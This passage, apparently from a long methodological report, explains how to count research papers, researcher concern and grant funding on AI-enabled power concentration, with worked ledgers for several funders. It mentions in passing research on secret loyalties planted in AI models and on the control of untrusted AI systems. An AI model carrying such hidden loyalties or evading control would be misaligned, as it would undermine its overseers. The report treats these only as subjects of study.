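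Bias in the benchmark is a bigger worry than sampling error. People who know the field will suggest well-known papers, which tend to cite one another and share a vocabulary. A query built from that vocabulary finds them easily, so measured recall is too high and the estimated total too low. If the query finds 60% of the benchmark but only 40% of everything relevant, the true total is 300, above the top of both ranges. Doubling the number of papers from the usual organisations would help less than asking a competition lawyer or a scholar of military coups for suggestions.

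Coders' judgment also adds uncertainty. If a strict coder accepts 90 of the 400 hits and a generous one accepts 150, the estimated totals at 60% recall are 150 and 250, before sampling error. A published count should give the range under both strict and generous coding, along with the query, the databases, the date of the search and the list of named papers.

### What existing classifications contain

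No published count of papers on AI power concentration seems to exist. Several teams have sorted AI safety research into categories, but almost none of them included a category for this subject. Without one, their results don't show how many papers address it, or whether any do.

The study by Delaney and colleagues, now mainly of historical interest, shows the difference between finding no papers on a topic and not looking for them. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by hand into 11 categories. Improving human feedback had 31 papers, and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) had 19. The researchers looked for papers in two other categories, the safety of interacting AI systems and the control of untrusted ones, and found none. They had no category for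 people using AI to seize power, so their results don't show whether the companies had published on it. The three papers under "power-seeking tendencies" are about AI systems that seek power.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* has much newer data. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, including two of the three for 2026. It classed 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety, and the yearly share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. None of the 17 subdomains is for power concentration. The nearest are policy and governance, with 26 papers, and strategy and forecasting, with eight. Every label and the model's reasoning are public, so somebody could check those 34 papers in an afternoon. But that wouldn't give a full count, because a technical paper on secret loyalties could easily be under red-teaming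 (286 papers) or adversarial robustness (298).

The largest of these counts uses a definition that excludes much of the subject. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, trained a classifier on articles that its staff had labelled as AI safety or not. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* limits the field to making AI systems do their intended job with few direct side effects. An article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some types of government would not qualify, and most public-policy research probably wouldn't either. The definition suits a study of engineering, but it leaves out the danger of AI systems that work as intended for someone seizing power, such as a robot army that obeys a usurper.

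ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO's newer page, *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024 and lists 11,829 articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles. The two releases don't form a trend, because the number of articles with American authors fell from about 13,500 (30% of the total) in the older one, even though the newer period should contain more research. The most likely explanation is a change in the data or the classifier.

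*Real-World Gaps* covers a narrower pool of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers classed 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability, and none of their eight categories is for power concentration. They also searched titles and abstracts for keywords in eight areas of risk, such as medicine, finance and copyright. Power concentration was not one of these areas, so it can't be among the gaps they report. Most of the pool was unlikely to contain such work anyway. They included all research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites, but took papers from OpenAlex only if the title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", which political scientists writing about coups have little reason to use.

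Only Slattery and colleagues have a category that names the problem. By March 2026 their repository contained 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and one of its 24 subdomains is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Hung and colleagues later used this subdomain to score American policy documents. An early draft called it just "unfair distribution of benefits", and a later revision added "power centralization", so it combines concerns about dictatorship and about who profits from AI. Coders also put each risk in only one subdomain, so some relevant entries are probably under disinformation and surveillance. The repository counts each risk that a framework mentions, even in a single line, but leaves out a full report on coups unless the report also proposes a general classification of AI risks.

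| Classification | Corpus | Method | Size | Categories | Own category for power concentration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers from three AI companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | Hand sorting | 80 papers | 11 | No |
| ETO | English-language articles on AI, 2018–2023 | Classifier trained on staff labels | About 45,000 articles | One, AI safety | No, and the definition excludes much of it |
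| *Real-World Gaps* | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, January 2020 to March 2025 | Language model, plus keywords | 1,178 of 9,439 papers | 8, plus 8 keyword areas | No |
| Slattery and colleagues | 74 frameworks of AI risks, collected to December 2025 | Hand coding | 1,725 risks | 24 | Shared with unfair distribution of benefits |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Language model | 2,328 of 55,794 papers | 17 | No |

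Readers also can't use the table to calculate work on power concentration as a share of AI safety research. The invented estimate of 200 papers would be 0.4% of the ETO total and almost 9% of the conference total, but neither percentage is meaningful because the 200 papers came from different sources than the totals. A fair comparison would search for both subjects in the same databases over the same years.

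### What paper counts leave out

Reports and forum posts are the largest visible gap in paper counts. The conference study acknowledges that preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of AI safety work and that its figures omit them. The omission matters more for power concentration, since Forethought's report on coups and the 80,000 Hours profile both appeared on the organisations' own websites. A count limited to journals and conferences could look thorough but miss the best-known work on the subject.

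Including forum posts creates the opposite problem, because a short post would count as much as a long report. Setting a minimum length helps, as does requiring each post to contain its own argument or evidence. Whatever the rule, the total should be broken down into formal papers, reports and posts.

Unpublished work is harder to account for. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may hold back research because publishing it would tell adversaries which defences they need to overcome, help competitors, or take time that nobody wants to spend writing a paper. A company that had analysed how its own executives might plant a secret loyalty would have all three reasons not to publish. In the *Real-World Gaps* data, the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and the researchers suggest that the company may be deliberately publishing less for competitive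 reasons. A falling count can therefore reflect more secrecy rather than less work. Correcting for recall won't fix this, because private documents can't enter the benchmark.

Chinese-language work is missing from these counts. ETO's figures cover only articles with English titles and abstracts, and Slattery and colleagues excluded non-English documents because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. Even in English, Chinese institutions contributed to 6,772 of the AI safety articles in ETO's newer data, second only to American ones, and their yearly output more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2024. The amount of Chinese writing on AI power concentration is unknown. Translating the English query would be a weak way to measure it, because people writing about state power may use indirect terms. A Chinese-speaking researcher would need to build a separate search vocabulary and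 benchmark. Until then, the title of any count should say that it covers only English-language work.

### What researchers worry about

Surveys can detect interest that has not yet led to papers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to a survey and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.9% (about 145 people) named the concentration of power. Similar shares named alignment and control (4.0%) and existential risk (3.4%), and the differences between these three figures could be due to chance. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%.

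By this measure, researchers are roughly as worried about power concentration as about alignment, although the conference data contain 457 papers on alignment training alone. The comparison is unreliable because many of these respondents may have had ordinary market dominance in mind. O'Donovan and colleagues define the category as control of AI by a few dominant actors, and their sample answer is a complaint that corporations own the computing capacity, data and software.

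The percentages also depend on how finely the researchers divided the answers. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team tried automated methods before sorting the answers by hand, and that she did most of the sorting. They ended up with 51 codes and gave some answers more than one. The codes for technology companies (2.1%) and the profit motive (3.2%) are close in meaning to power concentration, and merging all three would raise its share to as much as 9.2%. Merging alignment with existential risk would give up to 7.4%. The survey is also older than its publication date suggests, because the team collected responses in June and July 2024, before Forethought's report on coups. All responses were in English.

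A later study found much greater concern. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. Asked to pick their top three concerns from the repository's 24 risks, 23.5% chose power centralization, which ranked second, behind cyberattacks and weapons. Most of the difference from 3.9% probably comes from how the question was asked. Random picks would give each risk 12.5%, and seeing a list reminds people of dangers they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The experts also saw the repository's broad definition, so some of them may have had inequality in mind. Still, 23.5% is nearly double the random rate, and the panel ranked the risk above misalignment.

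Agendas for future research are another sign of attention, and AI power concentration is much less visible in them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities. Its four main parts cover assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them and making society more resilient. No heading in its table of contents mentions power concentration. The Future of Life Institute, which had already funded work on the problem, was represented on the steering committee, so the omission is unlikely to come from ignorance.

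The document's scope explains much of this. It is an agenda for technical research, and the contributors say it is not a policy document, which leaves little room for courts, elections or military command. Some of their priorities would still help against a power grab. For example, they want ways to verify human oversight when a company uses AI to supervise its own AI development, which could make it harder for an insider to corrupt the process. The group also looked for problems on which rival companies and governments have a common interest. That may have mattered too, because rivals may find it easier to agree about preventing bioweapons than about which of them might become too powerful.

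## Adding up the grants made for this purpose

Grants are firmer evidence of commitment than survey answers or research agendas, because somebody has paid for the work. Few funders have issued a call for proposals on AI power concentration, so there are few to check. But their grants are hard to add up, because funders announce budgets that differ from what they award, pass money to one another, and support whole organisations in which only some of the staff work on the problem.

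A counter can handle this with a ledger that has one row per grant, built in six steps:

1. List the funders. Start with those that have issued a call on the subject, then add any that support organisations known to work on it.
2. Extract the grants, with the recipient, amount, date and stated purpose of each. An announced budget isn't a grant and gets no row.
3. Date every grant by the same rule, either when the funder awarded it or when the money was due to be spent.
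4. Remove regranting. Count each dollar once, at the last transfer before it reaches the people who do the work.
5. Split general support by the share of the recipient's staff time or spending that goes to the topic.
6. Report a low total, with only the grants that clearly belong, and a high total that includes every plausible one.

Annual totals can differ a lot depending on whether grants are counted by award date or spending date. Suppose a funder awards $2 million a year for 18 months from October 2026. Counting by award date puts all $3 million in 2026. Counting by spending date puts $0.5 million in 2026, $2 million in 2027 and $0.5 million in 2028. Award dates are better for studying what funders decided, and spending dates are better for comparing funding with the number of people working in a given year.

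### The Future of Life Institute's programme

The Future of Life Institute offered between $1 million and $4 million in total to universities, charities and other non-profits, for projects of up to three years. It expected most budgets to be between $100,000 and $500,000, and had outside experts review the proposals confidentially in two rounds. The Institute's launch newsletter, *New $4 million grants program!*, and Northwestern University's notice to its researchers, *Future of Life Institute’s “How to Mitigate AI-Driven Power Concentration”* (2024), both give 15 September 2024 as the second-round deadline. The programme page now gives 31 October, so the Institute probably extended the deadline.

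It made 13 awards and has published summaries of nine projects. The table sorts these nine with the coding sheet.

| Project | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*: articles on how AI developers gain power in politics, information and military systems | Dedicated | Investigates steps towards lasting control |
| Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative: an index of how AI enables power concentration under every type of government | Dedicated | Measures the problem itself |
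| Formation Research: forecasts and tests for "lock-in", in which power structures become permanently fixed | Dedicated | Studies entrenchment |
| Review of laws and programmes on AI-enabled mass surveillance | Dedicated | Maps the likeliest scenarios for power concentration and looks for remedies |
| CalMatters and The Markup: data on who controls AI, and tracking of AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions | Dual-purpose | Could expose the capture of a legislature |
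| Center for AI Safety: a further call for research on tamper-resistant safeguards for open models | Dual-purpose | Could make it safer to share strong models widely |
| Institute for Security and Technology, with the Institute for Law & AI: guidance on national security in antitrust cases | Wider | Concerns competition policy, and could help or hinder a dominant firm |
| Mila: simulated social settings for testing defences against AI manipulation | Wider | Protects public debate in general |
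| OpenMined: a system that lets data owners keep control of their data and charge for each query | Wider | Concerns bargaining power in the data market |

The Center for AI Safety's award is the hardest to classify. The Institute argues in its summary that open models could spread access to AI, but that users can remove their safeguards by fine-tuning them (training them a little further). Safeguards that survived fine-tuning would remove one reason for keeping strong models closed. They would also help against ordinary misuse even if no company released anything new, so a strict coder could leave the award out.

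Classifying each project separately is the better basis for a narrow total, while all 13 awards belong in the high total. The Institute chose them under a call about power concentration, so it is fair to say that it intended all of them to address that subject. But the call was broad, so winning an award doesn't show that a project is about lasting control by a few people.

The programme page gives no amounts, so a counter has to use the individual grant records that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025. The largest award by far, listed in *OpenMined Foundation* (2025), is $1,661,750, more than three times the top of the expected range. *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025) lists $157,565, and *Formation Research* (2025) lists $80,300. A fourth record, *Peace Research and Education Program* (2025), lists $350,000 without describing the project, but its date suggests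 that it belongs to the same programme. The four grants total $2,249,615.

A secondary database puts the total for all 13 awards at about $5.6 million, well over the announced maximum of $4 million. The four records are too few to confirm or rule out that figure. The other nine awards would average about $372,000 if the database is right, or about $194,000 if the Institute kept to its maximum. Both averages are within the $100,000 to $500,000 the Institute expected for each award. Nine awards in that range would bring the programme's total to between $3.1 million and $6.7 million, but this is only a rough guide because two of the four recorded awards fall outside the range.

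A programme might exceed its cap for ordinary reasons. The Institute set the budget before it had seen any proposals, and warned that the actual total would depend on their quality. OpenMined's award alone is 42% of $4 million. The Institute commits money to multi-year projects one year at a time and renews it if progress is satisfactory, so a published amount could cover one year of a project or all of it.

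The narrow total is much smaller than either figure. Only two of the four dedicated projects have amounts recorded here, totalling $237,865. If the *Bulletin* and the surveillance review each received $100,000 to $500,000, dedicated work got between about $440,000 and $1.2 million, plus anything the undescribed awards would add. This total excludes the programme's largest known grant, which is for wider work.

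Some relevant grants may also lie outside the programme. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants*, which covers only some of its other awards that year, includes support for "Unmasking AI", a reporting initiative on the relationship between large technology companies and governments. That subject is close to the *Bulletin*'s, but the initiative also covers ethical risks and threats from AI in general, so it counts as wider work unless its output turns out to be mostly about who holds power.

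### Longview's call

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours wrote that it knew of only one public grant round on the problem, referring to the Institute's programme and citing its $4 million cap. Longview Philanthropy added a second round in 2026, with a deadline of 2 July. It had one track for projects and organisations and another for people's careers.

Typical grants on the first track were to be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, so a typical grant could total as little as $50,000 or as much as $3 million. Longview would consider proposals outside this range, and said it might offer larger renewals to projects that showed evidence of success. It invited applicants to submit an ambitious budget alongside their main one.

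The career track was for people moving into the field or building skills for it. Longview gave examples such as a law professor who needs to buy time out of teaching, a former intelligence officer interested in overseeing military AI, and a founder preparing to start an organisation. It expected to support most recipients for about three months and strong applicants for 6 to 12. These awards count as dedicated, but they pay for little working time, since it takes four three-month stipends to fund one person-year.

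Longview's terms differ from the Institute's in ways that affect the count. Longview accepted applications from companies as well as non-profits, provided the money served charitable purposes and companies made the results public, unless there were legitimate security reasons not to. The count should therefore include a company's grant but not its commercial income. Longview also excluded partisan proposals and any aimed at influencing elections, so the round's total won't include money for electoral campaigns on the issue.

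Longview hasn't announced a budget for the round. In late November 2026 applications were listed as closed on the call's page, with no number of applications, list of awards or total. The published terms are too broad to estimate the total. If Longview made ten typical grants (an invented number), they could total anywhere from $500,000 to $30 million. The call should appear in the ledger as a row with no amount. Its awards could easily exceed everything the Institute gave, so any total calculated before Longview publishes them is provisional.

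### Freedom and Fairness as stand-ins

Some funders publish much fuller records but don't label which grants address this problem. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Evaluators called recommenders estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant organisation. Software turns their estimates into suggested grants, and Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender.

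In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added two tracks, Freedom and Fairness, each with its own recommenders. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* calls a society free when people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power, and fair when morally arbitrary facts don't needlessly decide people's chances in life. It also warns that AI makes it easier to control others. These concerns are close enough to power concentration that someone counting grants might be tempted to use the tracks as a stand-in for it. The sums below come from the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

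| Recommended by | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | $3.29 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track | $2.26 million | $1.80 million |
| Simulated average of all recommenders | $1.69 million | $3.58 million |
| Total | $19.01 million | $34.33 million |

The reported rise in funding for freedom, more than fourfold in a year, seems overstated given who received the money. The Freedom Track's largest recommendation in 2025 was $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI systems escaping human control. The same track recommended $30,000 for an organisation that plans how to feed people after disasters, and $6,000 for Forethought, the group behind the report on AI-enabled coups. Forethought got most of its $103,000 from the Main Track.

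The fund cautions that the 2025 recommenders crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions lost some of their meaning. A track's total shows which projects its evaluators thought worth funding, whether or not they fit the track's theme.

Applicants' own labels are not much better. Applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11 million in 2025, while those aimed at both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million. Choosing both could bring an application to more evaluators, so the second figure probably includes many groups with only a loose connection to either. The tracks are useful for finding organisations to check, but none of these sums should go into a total for power concentration. The fund has planned a 2026 round with the same tracks, and anyone counting grants should check that round's recipients in the same way.

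Some of the money the fund recommends may also never be paid. In 2025, $9.71 million of the $34.33 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. These pledges made up $1,392,000 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1,607,000. A low total should leave out pledges until the matching donations have arrived.

The fund's early payments, which it calls speculation grants, are normally part of the recommended amount, so adding them to it would count the money twice. When the early payment is larger than the final recommendation, the early payment is the right figure, because that money has already gone out. The Center for AI Safety, for example, received $433,911 early and a final recommendation of $289,000.

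Published lists also change. An outside analyst's spreadsheet of the 2024 results had $19.39 million in recommendations, while the fund's current announcement has $19.01 million. The spreadsheet listed a $505,000 grant under Cassandra Research that the fund now lists under AI Futures Project, and a $365,000 grant under Cornell University that is now under the University of California, Berkeley. Anyone who merged the two lists by recipient would count $870,000 twice. Saving a dated copy of each source and matching grants by amount as well as name prevents this.

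### Splitting the money of mixed organisations

Nearly all of the fund's grants are for general support, which recipients can spend on any of their work. An outside analyst who wanted to know how much of the 2025 round went to AI dealt with this by reading the websites of all 89 recommended organisations and assigning each to one or two causes. The minimum for AI, $28.2 million, includes only organisations that work mainly or entirely on AI. The maximum, $30.6 million, adds the full grants of those that do some AI work. The analyst's best guess is the midpoint:

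(28.2 + 30.6) / 2 = $29.4 million

This method works well for AI because few of the organisations are mixed. If the analyst sorted the organisations correctly, the true figure is within $1.2 million, or about 4%, of the midpoint. The method is less precise for smaller causes. The range for biosecurity is $2.25 million to $2.88 million, or 12% either side of the midpoint. For global catastrophic risks other than AI and biology, the range is $30,000 to $292,000, so the midpoint of $161,000 could be off by 81%.

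AI power concentration is harder still to count. Two recipients in the 2025 round have a clear connection to it: Forethought and the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which was recommended for $706,000 and where Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, works. Both also do other research, so the minimum is zero and the maximum is their combined $809,000. The midpoint, about $405,000, is half the total of whichever grants the counter chose to list. Adding a third organisation with a $1 million grant would raise this "best guess" by $500,000, even if only one of its researchers had ever written about coups.

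Staff time is a better basis for splitting general support. For example, if two of an organisation's eight researchers work on power concentration, a quarter of its general support belongs in the count, or $100,000 of a $400,000 grant (all figures invented). The organisation can usually supply the share in one email. If it doesn't reply, the counter can use the 20% to 50% range for dual-purpose grants, as long as the ledger marks those shares as guesses. The minimum and maximum are still worth publishing, but the midpoint isn't for a subject this small.

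### Large databases and regranting

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, publishes its grants by recipient, amount and focus area. In mid-2025 its focus area for AI was "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", which included both a $100,000 boot camp on red-teaming at Berkeley and $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of Timaeus, a technical research group. The focus area is too broad for readers to find the grants on power concentration by filtering on it.

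Anyone counting grants has to search such a database by recipient instead, then read each grant title. The search can start with Forethought and the Institute for Law & AI, then move to the others that 80,000 Hours lists as having worked on the problem or shown interest in it: Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Future of Life Foundation. A grant for a named project on law-following AI can be counted at full value as dual-purpose work, subject to the usual share, but general support for the same institute has to be split first. Searches should also cover fiscal sponsors, charities that receive money on behalf of projects without their own legal status. In the 2025 Survival and Flourishing Fund round, for instance, Rethink Priorities was the receiving charity for $572,000 meant for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

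Grants to one organisation from different sources can be added together without double counting. Timaeus was also recommended for $276,000 in the 2025 round, so its income total should include both grants. Regranting can cause double counting, because the same dollar is recorded when an intermediary receives it and again when the intermediary passes it on. Open Philanthropy gave Longview $15,961,273 in general support in October 2024, and its database lists two more grants to Longview, of $4,020,258 and $595,426, for similar purposes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $522,000 for Longview in 2024.

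Together these transfers exceed $21 million, nearly four times the reported value of the Institute's whole programme. None of this money should be counted just because Longview later issued a call on power concentration. Longview works on several problems and has other donors, and general support also pays for its staff. Anyone compiling the total should count the grants that Longview itself makes under the call, then remove any earlier transfer that helped pay for them.

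A smaller example is in the Institute's programme, where the Center for AI Safety is using its award to run its own call. If the Center gives $80,000 to a university laboratory, the Institute's total already includes that money. Under the rule on regranting, the ledger should list the laboratory's grant and subtract the same amount from the Center's row, leaving only the cost of running the call.

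Tax filings can also list a grant that has already been counted. The Institute may pay through a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which a donor recommends grants. That charity is then the legal grantor, so its filings could show a payment that the Institute's website also lists.

### A low and a high total

With these corrections, the public record supports only a wide range for the total. The range covers grants from the first call in 2024 to late November 2026. It excludes grants from Coefficient Giving, which would have to be found through the search by recipient described above. Both columns also exclude foundation programmes on AI and democracy, because their scope is wider.

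| Entry | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute programme | $0.24 million: the two dedicated awards with known amounts | $5.6 million: all 13 awards, from the secondary database |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund support for Forethought, 2025 | $0: general support | $0.10 million: the full grant |
| Longview's 2026 call | No published amount | No published amount |
| Total | $0.24 million | $5.7 million |

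The high total is about 24 times the low one, and almost all of the difference comes from a single programme. Part of the difference comes from disagreement about whether a project on data markets belongs in the count, and the rest from missing information. The Institute's records of the other nine awards would narrow the range more than any refinement of the method, so they are the first thing to look up. Until then, $440,000 to $1.2 million is a more realistic estimate of the Institute's support for dedicated work than the low total, though it assumes two awards were of ordinary size.

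### Private money

80,000 Hours doesn't say how much private funding there is or who provides it. It links to a form, run by Forethought, for people who want to work on the problem, and notes that those who fill it in can sometimes get help with funding. Some money therefore reaches people through introductions, without any call for proposals or published award.

Donors might have good reasons not to publicise their grants. Longview calls the area sensitive and warns applicants that others could misinterpret or politicise their work. For example, both the donor and the researcher may prefer not to be publicly associated with research on how a head of state might misuse military AI.

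The size of the field gives a rough check on how much funding the grant total misses. One published headcount was perhaps a dozen people working full time. Assuming each costs $150,000 to $250,000 a year including overheads, the field spends $1.8 million to $3 million a year on them. The Institute's four dedicated awards couldn't cover that even if the recipients spent them in full in one year, and some of those awards also pay for journalists, whom the headcount may not include. So most of this money probably comes from general support, private gifts or grants that funders have filed under something else.

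Recipients are the best people to ask about funding, because they know all their sources of income, while each donor knows only its own gifts. Whoever is adding up the grants can ask each organisation how much it spent on work about power concentration in a given year, in bands such as under $100,000 or $100,000 to $500,000, and promise to publish only a combined figure. These spending figures replace the grants to those organisations in the total, since adding both would count the public grants twice.

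## Adding up wider spending on democracy, surveillance and competition

Totals for dedicated grants are small, but the field may look small only because these counts leave out courts, journalists, trade unions, competition lawyers and digital-rights groups. All of them worked against concentrated power long before anyone issued a grant call about AI coups.

Some academic work supports the objection. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) describes power as a core theme of research on fairness and accountability in AI, and cites examples from 2020 onwards. It discusses both the possibility that all humans will lose power and the possibility that power will collect in a "coding elite" of developers, executives, investors and professors. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) says that political economists, as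 well as AI safety researchers, have written about the problem at length.

80,000 Hours accepts that many people work on concentrated power in general, but says very few work on the kind AI would drive. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about how much credit to give the general work. One starting point is what funders of that work have paid for.

### Humanity AI

Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla. In October 2025 it pledged $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five subjects: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The examples given for security are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, so that subject has little to do with armies or coups.

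The pledge covers a pooled fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages for the coalition, and "aligned" grants that each foundation makes itself. The announcement doesn't break down the $500 million by these two categories or by the five subjects, and it doesn't show how much the foundations would have spent on these subjects anyway.

Actual grants from the pooled fund are much smaller. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), dated 12 May, covers $8 million for named recipients and $10 million for a later open call. Only the $8 million belongs in a ledger of grants. Under the rule on regranting, anyone who also searches the ten foundations' own databases should remove the foundations' payments into the pooled fund.

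Humanity AI (2026) opened the $10 million call on 10 September and closed it on 21 October. The call covered education, labour and the economy, and the arts and humanities, but not democracy or security. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) also ruled out projects that were mainly research, so a political scientist who only wanted to study AI-enabled coups could not have applied. Its examples include teachers drawing up AI guidelines for schools and a coalition of workers challenging AI surveillance in the workplace. The workers' project would fit the wider category. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million, so the call could fund 10 to 133 projects, and each will need sorting separately.

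### Sorting the first grants

The Ford Foundation's version of the May announcement lists a purpose for every grant. In the table, a grant passes the strict test if it would count as dedicated or dual-purpose under the coding sheet, and the loose test if it would fit only the wider category.

| Recipient and stated purpose | Amount | Test passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute: accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government | $500,000 | Loose |
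| Center for Democracy and Technology: civil rights and liberties | $500,000 | Loose |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice: accountability and repair for digital and AI harms | $500,000 | Loose |
| Distributed AI Research Institute: grassroots knowledge and power to shape AI | $500,000 | Loose |
| Pulitzer Center: training and connecting journalists who report on AI | $500,000 | Loose |
| TechEquity: holding the technology industry accountable for its economic effects | $500,000 | Loose |
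| AI Civics, led by Data & Society: giving communities a voice in how AI is built and used | $3,000,000 | Loose |
| Council on Foreign Relations: analysis and public discussion of AI issues | $500,000 | Neither |
| Kinfolk Tech: art, technology and collective memory | $500,000 | Neither |
| Partnership on AI: a forum for companies, academics and civil society | $500,000 | Neither |
| Student Defense: guidance for colleges adopting AI | $500,000 | Neither |

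None of the $8 million passes the strict test. Six grants of $500,000 each and the $3 million for AI Civics pass the loose test, for a total of $6 million. The remaining $2 million fails both tests.

AI Civics makes up half of the loose total, but its inclusion is borderline. The Mellon Foundation describes it as promoting public education and literacy as well as community decision-making. A coder who read it as mainly an education project would exclude it, reducing the loose total to $3 million.

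The strict total of zero may also be too low, because it relies on one-sentence descriptions of the grants. AI Now's grant covers AI in government, which could include work on officials who use AI to escape the usual checks. If the whole grant went to that, the strict total would be $500,000, about 6% of the money. The grant agreements or the recipients' later reports would settle this.

If grants were sorted by the funders' language instead, all $8 million would count, including the guidance for colleges. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* presents the grants as an attempt to shift power towards the public, and Mellon's announcement warns against concentrating opportunity "in the hands of a few". The Future of Life Institute used similar terms in its 2024 call on power concentration, which Northwestern University summarised as seeking a world of "meaningful human agency". Anyone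 adding up this spending should therefore classify each grant by its own purpose, not by the fund's theme.

### Other money, including cuts

Governments also pay for work against authoritarian control. The United States has long funded tools that help people in countries such as Iran and China get around internet censorship. Its Internet Freedom programme paid out well over $500 million in the past decade, including $94 million in 2024, according to one newspaper's analysis. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, then cut back the agencies involved. Staff resigned or lost their jobs, many projects ended permanently, and the main granting office gave out no money in 2025.

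The Open Technology Fund, a non-profit that directs roughly half of the programme's money, won a lawsuit that December to restore some of its funding. In *Renewing Support for the Open Technology Fund*, Luke Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asks Congress to give the fund at least $60 million for the 2027 fiscal year. The total excludes this sum because it is only a request. Even an approved budget might not turn into grants. Barry-Jester (2026), in *Huge grab of power*, reports that officials have largely refused to spend foreign aid as Congress ordered, so counters should use payments where they can find them.

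Most of this money would fall outside even the broadest total, which includes only work that involves AI. A tool for getting past a national firewall would count only if it involved AI, for example by defeating AI-driven censorship. The cuts are still relevant to the objection because they weaken people who already resist entrenched rulers. Humanity AI won't fill the gap, since it supports work based in the United States.

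Several private funds have grown over the same period. In 2026, the European AI & Society Fund launched a €2 million programme to counter the technology industry's dominance of public debate about AI. The programme offers grants of up to €150,000 for work on how people talk about data centres, jobs and young people's lives. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement will fund coverage of AI. Reporting on secret agreements between governments and AI companies would be dual-purpose, but product reviews would not count.

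The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the AI company, has given away far more. Its first People-First AI Fund paid $40.5 million to 208 organisations in December 2025 and later added $9.5 million, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. A second round paid $50 million to 163 organisations in October 2026. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists that round's priorities as community services, local arts and local journalism. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients explore how AI could help their work. Most of the grants would pass neither test, though some of those to local newsrooms might pass the loose one.

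| Source | Published amount | Status | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years from 2025 | $8 million awarded to named recipients in May 2026 | $6 million wider, $2 million outside |
| OpenAI Foundation | $100 million, 2025–2026 | Awarded | Mostly outside |
| US Internet Freedom programme | $94 million in 2024 | Paid, then cut in 2025 | Mostly outside, unless AI is involved |
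| AI journalism fund | $10 million, 2026 | Announced | Depends on the reporting |
| European AI & Society Fund | €2 million, 2026 | Call closed on 31 August | Mostly wider |

The dollar amounts in the second column add up to $704 million, but most of that is pledges and unrelated work. Grants that can be confirmed as passing the loose test total $6 million. Searching the foundations' own databases and the OpenAI Foundation's list of recipients would turn up more that qualify.

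The table has no row for competition policy because any figure would be a guess. The biggest actions there are government lawsuits, such as the one in which an American court found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. Enforcement agencies pay for these lawsuits from general budgets, and a case about search engines isn't necessarily about AI.

### AI as a question of corporate power

The AI Now Institute, which received one of the Humanity AI grants, does the kind of work that a strict count excludes. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the institute argues that a few large companies shaped the field to suit themselves. From around 2012, researchers found that they could improve AI models with more data and computing power. The companies that already had the most of both gained an advantage, hired the leading researchers and made size the measure of progress. Start-ups such as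 OpenAI and Anthropic then depended on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for backing.

AI Now is more concerned with whether OpenAI's power, tied to Microsoft's, is good for society than with whether ChatGPT is useful. It regards debate about "the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds" as a distraction, and says companies benefit when people treat artificial general intelligence as inevitable. Most of its evidence is about current practices, such as automated decisions in welfare, hiring and immigration enforcement that people have little chance to contest.

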